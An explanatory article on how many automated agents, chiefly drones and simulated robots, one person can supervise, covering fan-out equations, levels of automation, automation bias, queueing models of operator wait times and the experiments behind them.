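# How Many Automated Agents One Person Can Supervise

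## What it means to supervise many automated agents

Supervising an automated agent means giving it a goal, monitoring its progress and stepping in when it goes wrong. An agent can be any machine or program that acts for a time without instructions, such as a drone, robot, missile, road vehicle or AI program. The operator is whoever supervises it. Engineers and psychologists have long asked how many agents one operator can supervise at once, most of all in military aviation. In 2007, a Predator or Shadow drone still needed a crew of two, and the US Department of Defense wanted one person to be able to control several aircraft.

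One person cannot drive two cars at once, but can spend a day setting up a factory robot that then runs for days or months, and can set up others in the meantime. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, explained the difference by comparing the machine's working time with the person's. A car is moving nearly all the time that somebody steers it, and the driver can ignore it only for a moment. The factory robot does nothing useful during set-up and afterwards needs hardly any attention. Olsen and Wood call the number of robots one person can operate simultaneously the fan-out, and they estimate it by dividing the time a robot stays usefully active after a command by the time the person has to spend on it.

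The driver and the factory technician could be the same person, so capacity depends on the task and the automation, not just on the person. *Teams*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction, adds that capacity also depends on the available means of communication. It describes field trials in search and rescue that strongly supported the view that a single robot needs at least two people. Some researchers therefore prefer to ask how many people a fixed number of robots requires. Human limits still matter because attention is scarce, and the design of the agent and its task determine how much attention each agent uses.

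### Supervisory control and its three loops

Engineers call this supervisory control. The name comes from an analogy with the workplace, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. The more capable the staff, the less the manager needs to be involved. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. On the strict definition, the computer must close a control loop by itself, meaning that it senses the effects of its own actions and corrects them, while the operator sets the starting conditions and adjusts them from time to time. A looser definition also covers a computer that only translates commands, for instance by turning a brief one into a series of detailed movements without immediate feedback.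 The operator may not know which kind of computer it is, since everything the operator sees or does passes through it.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the operator's job into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. The steps run at different speeds. Small corrections during monitoring take moments, an intervention that leads to new instructions takes longer, and lessons affect planning only slowly. One operator with one computer can serve many lower-level systems this way, which makes it possible to supervise several agents. But the operator cannot be aware of everything at once, and might be unable to weigh it all even with the information available. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted the system to supply only the information needed for a decision and to alert the operator to failures, which means the operator relies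 on the automation to report its own faults.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the work of controlling drones into three nested loops. The innermost loop is steering, which keeps the aircraft stable from one second to the next. The middle loop is navigation, which means following a route, arriving on time and staying out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop is mission management, where somebody has to look at what the sensors send back and decide what to do about it. Each loop depends on the ones inside it, so a stalled drone cannot follow its route or carry out its mission.

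Because of this order of dependence, steering cannot wait. Flying by hand also takes a great deal of mental effort, so the operator has only the remaining attention for navigation and the mission. Cummings and colleagues also drew a fourth loop, for the health of the aircraft's systems, with a dashed line because a busy operator gets to it only now and then. They cite numerous Predator crashes as examples of what happens when operators run out of attention or give it to the wrong loop. A second drone adds a second innermost loop, just as urgent as the first.

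The operator of many drones has to give up steering them. In every experiment that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had automated the innermost control loop, and none of them discussed having done so. All military drones already had this technology by 2007. Cummings and colleagues saw the remaining obstacle as cultural, because some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" the aircraft.

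### Levels of automation

A designer can automate part of a loop. The usual measure of how much is automated is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed for remotely controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It runs from fully manual work to a computer that acts without involving the human at all. Cummings and colleagues condensed it to six levels.

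| Step | Division of work between computer and operator | Original levels |
|---|---|---|
| I | The computer gives no help; the operator makes every decision and takes every action | 1 |
| II | The computer offers a complete set of options | 2 |
| III | The computer offers a selection of options | 3 |
| IV | The computer suggests one option and carries it out if the operator approves | 4 and 5 |
| V | The computer suggests one option and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time | 6 |
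| VI | The computer decides and acts without the operator | 7 to 10 |

The last row combines cases that differ in when, if ever, the operator is told what the computer did. In the version of the ten-level scale in Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, the computer acts and then informs the operator as necessary at level 7, only on request at level 8, only if its own program calls for it at level 9, and never at level 10. The operator can't prevent the action at any of these levels, but an operator who hears about a mistake a minute later may still be able to prevent the next one. The merged category is therefore a little too coarse for anyone interested in oversight.

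One drone can also operate at several steps at once. It might steer itself (step VI), propose routes for approval (step IV) and leave the operator to study its pictures unaided (step I). Calling a drone "highly automated" is therefore vague without naming the loop. When Cummings and colleagues compared earlier experiments, they graded each loop separately. They warned that the grades were approximate because they had assigned them after the fact to studies with other purposes.

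Higher levels of automation also cause problems. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a dynamic control task between people and automation. People benefited most when the automation carried out the actions, but only in normal conditions. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if it had been carrying out the actions for them. Designers who look only at normal operation will miss this problem.

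### Consent, exception and what the operator knows

Steps IV and V differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose one operator supervises six drones searching a flooded valley for stranded people, and one drone's software finds a shorter route across a ridge. Under management by consent, the drone proposes the route and circles until the operator approves. Under management by exception, it announces the route and takes it unless the operator objects in time. If the announcement comes twenty seconds before the turn, the operator has a veto window of twenty seconds.

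Consent is probably the safer rule with one drone, but each proposal becomes a task, and six drones produce more proposals than one. Utilisation measures the share of working time the operator spends on tasks. Someone who spends 45 minutes of each hour answering the drones has a utilisation of 75 per cent, and may spend much of the remaining 15 minutes finding out which drone to attend to next. Exception removes the obligation to answer, but it lets a distracted operator's silence count as agreement. In a survey of airline pilots by Olson and Sarter, described by Chen and colleagues, most preferred consent in ordinary circumstances, but preferred exception when they were short of time or heavily loaded, and also for tasks that were very complex or not very critical.

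An operator can be busy with the drones without understanding them. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This three-level definition goes back to a 1995 paper by Endsley. The valley operator might see that a drone's battery is at 30 per cent, realise that a headwind is draining it faster than planned, and foresee that the drone will not get home. An operator who reads the battery figure correctly can still fail at the other two levels.

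Automation bias is the habit of accepting what the automation proposes without checking it adequately. For example, a drone labels a warm chimney as a survivor, and the operator sends a boat without opening the picture. The habit is easy to acquire because the labels are usually right. Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunlap with simulated combat drones, in which operators came to accept the drones' mostly correct proposals automatically. They destroyed more non-targets under the higher levels of automation. The drones asked for approval first, but the operators' approval did not guarantee that they had checked.

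During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fired unless its crew vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people, when their crews did not veto the engagements. Cummings and colleagues treat this as a case of automation bias, but they also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the crews admitted they lacked training on a very complex system. With bad information and only 15 seconds to decide, the crews might have failed even without automation bias.

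### Mission success, workload and caught errors

An experimenter who puts one person in charge of six drones can measure mission success, for example by counting the survivors the drones find in an hour. The experimenter can also measure the operator's workload, from utilisation or the operator's own rating of effort. A third option, and the only one of the three that measures oversight directly, is to plant errors in the drones' proposals and count how many the operator notices and stops.

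An operator can score well on overall accuracy and have a light workload while catching no errors. Suppose the drones make 100 proposals in a shift, of which 95 are sound and five are wrong. One operator approves everything at a glance and makes 95 correct decisions with little effort. A second operator checks each proposal, stops four of the five bad ones and wrongly rejects three good ones. That makes 96 correct decisions, for much more work. Their overall scores are nearly equal, although the first operator let through five bad actions and the second let through only one.

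Experiments show the same split. Manzey and colleagues gave people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated control task while they also answered messages. Chen and colleagues report that the aid improved performance on both tasks, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of the participants followed it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports a similar pattern from a laboratory comparison of the same events with and without a decision aid. The aid modestly improved performance when it made no error, but it also caused people to miss events they would otherwise have caught. An average over the whole session could have made the aid look like a success despite these misses.

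Trained professionals also miss changes. In a study of flight planning by Muthard and Wickens, also in Chen and colleagues' review, pilots noticed only about 30 per cent of the changes that should have made them revise their plans. In a study by Mumaw and colleagues, another group of pilots noticed one out of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated system. These pilots were not supervising fleets, so the results are not direct evidence about supervising six drones, but they suggest that missed changes are common even before the number of agents goes up.

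Workload is an awkward measure of oversight because checking the automation adds to it. Ruff and colleagues had people control up to four simulated drones, with automation that was right 95 per cent of the time. Participants reported a higher workload under management by consent than under management by exception because they were double-checking the automation. A designer who aimed only to lower workload might have removed that checking. A very high workload is still a bad sign, since an overloaded operator has no time to check. A low workload may mean that the agents need little help or that the operator has stopped checking them.

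The third measure best fits how recent writing on AI defines oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that an overseer has to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and that oversight succeeds when it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three forms that effective oversight can take: error detection; handover, where a person takes control once the system fails or reaches its limits; and synergy, the most demanding, where person and machine together do better than either would alone. Handover is a safeguard, but when an alert from the machine triggers it, it doesn't test whether the operator would have spotted an unannounced fault.

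Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to measure whether oversight is effective. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the operator has been trained and knows about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can have people monitor a system for a set period and see whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. The checklist takes little effort, but an operator who never catches a bad output could pass it. The experiment is laborious and needs specialists, and its results may not carry over to another setting. Researchers also have to count false alarms, because an operator who vetoed every proposal would stop every error but block every correct proposal too. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based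 Systems*, therefore treat the task as one of signal detection, the branch of psychology that scores people on both the signals they catch and the ones they report when none is there.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the field judges agents by speed, accuracy and throughput and treats human oversight as a separate matter, as though having an overseer made the oversight reliable. It is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, but its criticism also applies to much of the older work on drones. Cummings and colleagues found that the experiments they reviewed generally lacked measurable performance standards and usually relied on an expert observer to judge whether the operator was doing acceptably. Only a few of those experiments examined how the automation's reliability affected the operator, and an experiment in which the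 automation never errs can't test whether the operator would catch an error.

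## How long each agent can be left alone

Suppose a drone can search its part of the flooded valley for nine minutes before it needs new instructions, and the operator takes one minute to work out what it needs and give the instructions. In those nine minutes the operator can spend a minute on each of nine other drones, and gets back to the first just as its time runs out. One operator can therefore keep ten drones working:

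fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 9 / 1 + 1 = 10

Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore an agent before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the agent's situation and deal with it. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other agents the operator can attend to while ignoring the first, and adding one for the first agent gives the total.

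One operator can handle ten drones only if their requests come exactly a minute apart and the operator works without a break, at 100 per cent utilisation. If two drones need help in the same minute, one of them has to wait.

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, arrived at the equation by asking what share of the operator's time one robot takes up. They call this share robot attention demand:

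robot attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Each drone in the example takes up 10 per cent of the operator's time, and fan-out is one divided by that share. *Plan or not* (2014) applies this to a simulated search-and-rescue task and gives a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that can plan and 1.66 for one that can't, or about 43 and 60 per cent of the operator's time. One person could therefore supervise two robots that can plan or one that can't, provided that adding the second robot doesn't make the first harder to look after.

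An agent's neglect time depends on its task and on how well it must perform. Olsen and Goodrich describe how a robot's effectiveness drops the longer its operator stays away. Neglect time ends when effectiveness falls to the lowest acceptable level, so a higher standard gives the same robot a shorter neglect time and a smaller fan-out. Denser obstacles also shorten neglect time. A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the task and the standard are reported with it.

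Halving the drones' interaction time to 30 seconds would raise fan-out from 10 to 19, as would doubling their neglect time to 18 minutes, but in practice changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Neglect time can also rise without any benefit. An operator can ignore a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to run into an obstacle, but the robot also takes longer to reach the target.

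### Why operators step in early

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. The results did not fit the fan-out equation, so they went back to videotapes of people using the robots. These operators left the robots alone for much less time than the measurements implied. They could see a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it before it got there. They also didn't trust it to get around small obstacles, so they gave it short, safe stretches to cover. And the measurement left out the time a robot kept moving while its operator was dealing with it.

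Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

If an agent keeps working while the operator deals with it, its activity time is the neglect time plus the interaction time. For the drones that is ten minutes, and both equations give a fan-out of ten. If the agent stops during the interaction, as a factory robot does during set-up, its activity time is only nine minutes. The new equation then gives a fan-out of nine, because one of the operator's ten agents is always idle.

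Activity time is easier to measure, but it depends on the operator as well as the robot. An operator who doubts a robot's distance counter may watch the robot all the way to the next turn. The robot is active during that time, but the operator can't help another one.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a new model that splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out people achieve falls further below that limit as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability grows. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated what people achieved. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports that the new approach predicted fan-out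 better than the older models across three experiments. If this is right, doubling the time a robot can manage by itself could change fan-out little until operators raise their estimates.

### What fills the interaction time

Interaction time is harder to pin down, because most of it passes in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts:

1. Monitoring and selection: looking over all the robots and deciding which one needs attention next.
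2. Context switching: recalling or finding out what that robot was doing and what problems it has.
3. Problem solving: working out what it should do now.
4. Command: using the mouse, keyboard or joystick to tell it.

An operator with one robot and nothing else to do mostly solves problems and gives commands. With more robots, the operator has more of them to look over and is more likely to have forgotten what each one was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought the resulting context switching would probably be the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Switching is harder when the robots differ, because the operator must also remember what each kind can do. Problem solving depends mainly on the task and the robot's intelligence, and Olsen and Wood considered giving the command a minor part of the total interaction time.

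This makes the equation circular, because fan-out depends on interaction time and interaction time depends on the number of agents. Suppose each additional drone in the valley adds three seconds to every interaction. With seven drones, an interaction takes 78 seconds and the operator can just keep up. An eighth drone raises that to 81 seconds and the operator falls behind, although the simple equation predicts a limit of ten. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises the limit only to 12, while the simple equation gives 19. The three seconds are invented, but if interaction time grows steadily with the number of agents, each improvement in the agents raises fan-out by less than the simple equation predicts.

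### The maze races

To test their equation, Olsen and Wood had people search simulated mazes for targets using three types of robot. The "simple" robot drove straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles and kept heading for its goal, but got trapped in dead ends. The "plan" robot detected every obstacle within a certain radius and worked out the shortest way past them. The operator directed all three types by dragging a marker to where the robot should go, and could see only the parts of the maze that robots had already visited.

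Olsen and Wood's first participants were students who worked alone for a fixed payment, and some made little effort. The researchers then put eight people in a room, gave them identical mazes and offered cash prizes for the fastest, and fan-out rose sharply. Each person ran eight races, with ten targets to find and 18 robots available. The researchers supplied more robots than anyone could use so that the average number in motion would estimate fan-out.

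| Condition | Measure | Simple | Bounce | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% obstacles | Fan-out | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| 35% obstacles | Interaction effort | 3.06 | 2.77 | 2.88 |
| 22% obstacles | Fan-out | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| 22% obstacles | Interaction effort | 2.88 | 3.38 | 2.69 |
| 35% obstacles, small screen | Fan-out | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |
| 35% obstacles, small screen | Interaction effort | 4.48 | 3.47 | 3.63 |

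Better robots and easier mazes each raised fan-out, and combining them raised it most. In the denser maze, the plan robot stayed active 3.3 times as long after each command as the simple robot, and its fan-out was 3.5 times as high. The same people could keep between one or two and nine robots moving, depending on the robots and the maze.

The interaction effort in the table is Olsen and Wood's substitute for interaction time, which they could not measure directly. They calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, and called it effort rather than time because neither quantity was exact. All three robots had the same controls, so they reasoned that the effort should also be the same if the equation was right. In the first two sets of races, they found no statistically significant difference between the robots. They then shrank the screen from 1600×1200 to 800×600 pixels, so that people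 had to scroll around the maze. Effort rose by 46 per cent for the simple robot and by about 25 per cent for the other two. An increase was expected with a worse interface, but the equation does not explain why effort now differed between the robots. Olsen and Wood's explanation was that people with barely one simple robot in motion spent nearly all their time entering commands and hardly any planning.

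A constant interaction effort is weaker evidence than it appears. Average activity time is the total time the robots spent moving divided by the number of commands, and fan-out, as measured here, is the same total divided by the length of the race. Interaction effort is the first divided by the second, so the total cancels. Apart from small differences in averaging, this leaves the length of the race divided by the number of commands, which is the average time between commands. In the races, people gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had. This supports the equation, because it is what one would expect if every command took a fixed amount of attention and the operator was the bottleneck. It doesn't show how long an interaction took, because the time between commands also includes time spent daydreaming or watching a robot that needed no help.

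In a fourth set of races, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. Tripling the simple robot's speed cut its fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one going all the time. When the bounce robot's speed increased fivefold, its fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and its interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood took the drop in interaction effort as a sign that people with fewer active robots spent less time on monitoring and context switching.

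The speed results also show that a high fan-out is not always desirable. If the speed settings are proportional to real speed, the fastest bounce robots together covered about 80 per cent more ground per minute than the slowest, although far fewer of them were moving at any time. A manager who cared about the search would therefore choose the fast robots, despite their lower fan-out.

All these figures come from short races between motivated people, with simulated robots that never crashed. Olsen and Wood acknowledged that people would trust real robots less and leave them alone for shorter periods.

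### Plateaus and saturated tasks

Counting moving robots is a convenient way to estimate fan-out, but a moving robot may be achieving nothing. A more direct method is to give people two robots, then three, then four, and measure how much of the task they complete. Results should improve until the operator has no attention left, then level off. Olsen and Wood call this the fan-out plateau. Beyond it, extra robots may make results worse if they keep needing attention. The method is slow because researchers have to test many people at every team size, and a realistic task can take from 20 minutes to several hours.

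Results can also level off because the task doesn't need more robots. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. If a maze contains two targets in plain view, a third robot adds nothing, even if the operator has attention to spare. Crowding has the same effect. In Olsen and Wood's early tests, all the robots started in one corner and blocked each other, and people concentrated on the leading robots instead of moving the others forward. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze solved this. The number of active robots still fell towards the end of each search, as the unexplored area shrank.

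A plateau in performance at six robots could mean that one person can manage only six, or that there was only enough work for six. One way to tell is to improve the interface and repeat the experiment. If people then get more done with eight robots than with six, their attention was the limit.

### Predicting a team from one robot

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) proposes a way to predict how a robot team would perform without testing every team size. The method is to measure how one robot's performance changes with and without attention, then calculate the team's performance from that. The paper calls the combination of neglect time and interaction time the robot's neglect tolerance.

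In one experiment, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. A student could work with a robot for as long as seemed necessary, then clicked a button to leave it. The computer then locked the student out for a random period, up to 60 seconds for the most independent type of robot. In the meantime, the student looked after a second robot or did two-digit arithmetic. The software continuously recorded how fast each robot was approaching its goal, as a fraction of the fastest possible approach. These measurements gave one curve for how this speed declined during neglect and another for how it recovered once the student came back.

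The lockout kept people from stepping in early, a problem that had spoiled Olsen and Wood's first measurements. After 30 seconds alone, a robot following a series of points on a map was still performing at about 40 per cent of its capacity. Robots that needed directions at each junction or were steered by joystick had dropped to zero or close to it, though the joystick robot recovered fastest. Crandall and Goodrich write in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* that the software had to cut off joystick control after ten seconds, because students had little reason to let go of a robot that would stop being useful as soon as they did.

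A smaller study with a real robot in a condemned building gave a more mixed result. Eight people played Tetris while the robot was unattended. The robot again held up better under neglect when it followed map points, but its peak performance was higher when it took directions at each junction. Crandall and colleagues attributed the difference largely to navigation errors, since the robot could not always determine its exact position on the map.

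To test their predictions, they measured two types of robot with 13 people and calculated how quickly teams of three would find nine goals. One type needed directions at each junction, and the other could explore a chosen region by itself. Another 24 people then managed the teams, which covered all four possible mixtures of the two types. The predicted times were close to the actual ones in the simplest mazes, and the predicted ranking of the teams was almost identical to the actual one. In complex mazes, teams made up mostly or entirely of the less independent robots finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had parked robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, but the calculation treated each robot's work as separate.

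This is good evidence that measurements of one robot can help a designer choose between types of robot for a small team. Every team had three robots, so the study did not test how many one person can manage.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze within eight minutes. They lost any robot still inside at the end. The number of objects they fetched levelled off at six robots, but they lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six.

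Using measurements from a single team size, the equation predicted the right range when that team had six or eight robots, but gave lower answers when it had fewer, because neglect time grew with team size. People with two robots rerouted a robot whenever it seemed to behave oddly, while people with eight tended to leave robots alone until they arrived. People with larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, on longer trips. Adding wait time to interaction time in the equation made the predictions steadier but too low. None of the four methods compared predicted the right range consistently.

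Interaction time was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, although Olsen and Wood had expected it to grow with the team. However, Crandall and Cummings treated the time spent choosing a robot as a separate quantity, so their figure leaves out one of the parts that should grow. They also estimated that people chose the right robot to help less often as the team grew.

### What the equation leaves out

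The basic equation assumes identical agents. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each agent's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with the rest of the team. This check can be too strict. Suppose every interaction takes a minute, and one drone needs attention after three minutes while the others can be left for nine. The check allows a team of only four. But an operator who returned to the first drone every fourth minute could handle seven others in between, for a team of eight.

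The equation also uses average times, and researchers disagree about which way this biases the result. Mau (2007) found in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* that when times vary or robots differ, the largest manageable team is at least as big as the equation predicts, and sometimes bigger. Perkins and colleagues found that the usual models overestimate how many robots a person can manage. These findings may be compatible, because Mau used mathematics and simulation to work out what a good schedule allows, while Perkins and colleagues measured what people did. The measurements of people are the safer guide for planning a real operation.

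People also switch between agents less efficiently than the equation assumes. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the equation ignores false alarms, when the operator attends to a robot that needs no help and has less time for the others. The equation also assumes that the agents work independently. If one drone has to wait for another to finish, late help for the drone that is still working delays both.

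The equation's most serious omission for oversight is that it doesn't measure whether the operator catches errors. When a robot in the maze got stuck, it stopped moving, and anyone could see it. But a drone that flies its whole route with its camera pointing the wrong way counts as active for all nine minutes. An operator who spots the problem and interrupts the flight shortens the drone's activity time, which lowers the measured fan-out. Interacting with an agent may not expose the fault either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code, found that participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect.

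Even a perfectly attentive operator with ten drones sees each one for one minute in ten, so an error that begins just after a visit can continue for nine minutes. If the operator spends an extra 30 seconds per visit looking for faults that the drone has not reported, fan-out falls from ten to seven.

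## Waiting, queues and agents nobody notices

The limit of ten drones assumes evenly spaced requests, but real requests bunch together. If three drones over the flooded valley need new instructions in the same minute, the operator handles one immediately, another waits a minute and the last waits two. The operator may have been idle just before, but could not have used that time to handle requests that had not yet arrived.

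### When requests collide

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of these delays. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, treat the operator as the only server in a queue. The customers are tasks such as rerouting a drone or firing at a target, and an urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one. The simplest kind of queue has no interruptions. Requests arrive at random, the operator takes them in order, and handling times vary randomly around an average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). The average wait before the operator turns to a request is then

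average wait = interaction time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

Suppose each drone sends a request every ten minutes on average, and the operator takes an average of one minute to handle it. With seven drones, utilisation is 70 per cent and the average wait is 2.3 minutes. With nine, utilisation is 90 per cent and the average wait is 9 minutes. With ten, requests arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the queue tends to keep growing for as long as the shift lasts.

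Going from seven drones to nine adds less than a third to the operator's work but makes the average wait almost four times as long. With seven drones, the operator has 30 per cent of the time to spare and can clear a backlog fairly quickly. With nine, only 10 per cent is spare, so the operator will probably still be working on the backlog when the next cluster of requests arrives. Individual waits also vary a good deal by chance. With seven drones, the operator can answer three requests in ten immediately, and the others wait 3.3 minutes on average.

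Uneven handling times make the waits longer. If every request took exactly one minute, the average wait would be half as long. In *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme (2009) simulated mixed teams of vehicles and found that average waits got longer when the variation in handling times exceeded 40 per cent.

The simple formula overstates the waits because a waiting drone sends no new requests. With nine drones, the formula implies that an average of nine are waiting or receiving attention, which would leave none in the air to send the requests that create the queue.

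The remedy is a finite-population correction, which engineers also use to work out how many machines one mechanic can keep running. For N drones, the formula for the wait becomes

average wait = N × interaction time / utilisation − neglect time − interaction time

The part before the first minus sign is the average time between two requests from the same drone. Subtracting the time the drone spends working and the time the operator spends on it leaves the wait. Utilisation is no longer simply N times 10 per cent, because waiting drones send fewer requests. It comes from

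1 / (1 − utilisation) = the sum, for k from 0 to N, of N! / (N − k)! × (interaction time / neglect time)^k

Each term in the sum is the likelihood that k drones need the operator at the same moment, relative to the likelihood that none does. With the earlier neglect time of nine minutes and interaction time of one minute, the results are:

| Drones | Average wait, simple formula | Average wait, corrected | Utilisation, corrected | Drones working at any moment, corrected |
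|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.3 min | 1.0 min | 64% | 5.7 |
| 9 | 9.0 min | 1.6 min | 78% | 7.0 |
| 10 | no stable value | 2.0 min | 83% | 7.5 |
| 12 | no stable value | 3.1 min | 92% | 8.3 |
| 15 | no stable value | 5.3 min | 98% | 8.8 |
| 20 | no stable value | 10.0 min | over 99% | 9.0 |

After the correction, each further drone adds less than the one before, with no sudden change at ten. These diminishing gains produce the plateau that Olsen and Wood described. Going from ten drones to twenty adds only one and a half working drones but makes every drone in trouble wait five times as long. Someone who counted only the working drones might still call the larger team an improvement.

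How much a wait matters depends on the slack in the schedule. Mitchell and colleagues note that a drone due to arrive early at its target can wait for a while with almost no effect, until one more delay can make it miss the target. Waiting can be dangerous even with a single drone. They attribute the crash of a Predator in Bosnia in 1999 to icing, which gave its crew so much extra work that the aircraft waited too long for help.

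### Deciding, queueing and not noticing

The queue formulas assume that the operator knows about every request as soon as it arrives. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption and divided a drone's waiting into three kinds. A drone waits while the operator decides what to do about it, while the operator is busy with another drone, and while the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They added the waiting to the fan-out equation:

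fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time here means the time an agent spends in the queue plus the time before the operator notices it needs attention. It excludes decision time, which is already part of interaction time. If each drone in the valley waits two minutes per request, fan-out falls from ten to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

This answer uses a wait of two minutes, which is the average with ten drones. With four drones, the corrected formula gives a wait of about 20 seconds, and the revised equation then gives a fan-out of 7.6. The wait and the fan-out are consistent at six drones, where the average wait is about 43 seconds and the equation gives 6.2. Using a wait measured with one team size to make predictions for another will therefore give a misleading figure.

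The equation also counts the whole wait as time that takes up the operator's attention. But while one drone waits, the operator is working on another, and the equation already counts that work as the other drone's interaction time. Wait time in the equation is best understood as a penalty for poor service. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result as a cautious upper limit rather than an exact prediction. Even so, when Crandall and Cummings added wait time to the equation in their maze experiment, the predictions were too low.

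Unlike queueing, failing to notice requests leaves the operator's time free. Suppose an operator supervises nine drones, and requests go unnoticed for an average of three minutes before joining the queue. By the corrected formula, the average total wait rises from 1.6 minutes to 4.1, while the operator's utilisation falls from 78 per cent to 64. A manager who watched only utilisation would see an operator with more time to spare and might assign more drones.

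Some problems are much easier to miss than others. An engine failure happens at a definite moment and can trigger an alarm. Mitchell and colleagues contrast this with a robot whose direction sensor is slightly out of adjustment, so it drifts further off course the longer it travels. They expected operators to miss more problems when overloaded, but also when they had so little to do that they became bored or complacent.

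### Twelve people with four drones each

Cummings and Mitchell measured the three delays in an experiment that Mitchell and colleagues had described at greater length in 2005. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air-defence sites. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets, and nine had flying experience, but none had operated real military drones. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a minimum standard before the test.

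The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets, each with a 30-second window for arming and firing. The operator had to change the plans after unexpected events such as a new threat, a cancelled target or a fault that forced a drone to return to base. The operator also answered questions from a simulated commander. Each operator completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. The simulation ran at several times normal speed.

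The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three, each with different software:

- The manual group worked from a table of targets and times.
- The passive group had the same information as a coloured timeline.
- The active group had the timeline and software that highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule.
- The super-active group had the timeline and software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

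A drone counted as waiting when it was no longer advancing the mission, for example when it circled over a target without firing or flew through a danger zone. The researchers worked out the cause of each wait from the recorded mouse clicks, the drones' positions, screenshots and their own notes. The table gives the results for all twelve people, with the share for deciding calculated as the remainder.

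| Cause of waiting | Average per session | Share with 7 events | Share with 13 events | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 82 seconds | about 32% | about 17% | −0.26 |
| Queueing | 35 seconds | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
| Not noticing | 264 seconds | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |

Failure to notice caused most of the waiting in both sessions. The time lost to it was significantly longer in the busy session. Its share of the waiting also rose, from 63 to 72 per cent, but this increase was not statistically significant. The share caused by queueing doubled, which was a statistically significant change. At least one drone was waiting for nearly six minutes of an average session.

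These figures probably overstate how much the operators failed to see. In the 2005 report, "not noticing" means any waiting that the researchers did not attribute to deciding or queueing. An operator who saw a drone circling and chose to leave it there could therefore be counted as not noticing it, and some overloaded operators did give up on a drone. The correlation with performance is also partly built into the measures, because a missed target both lowered the operator's score and added 30 seconds of waiting.

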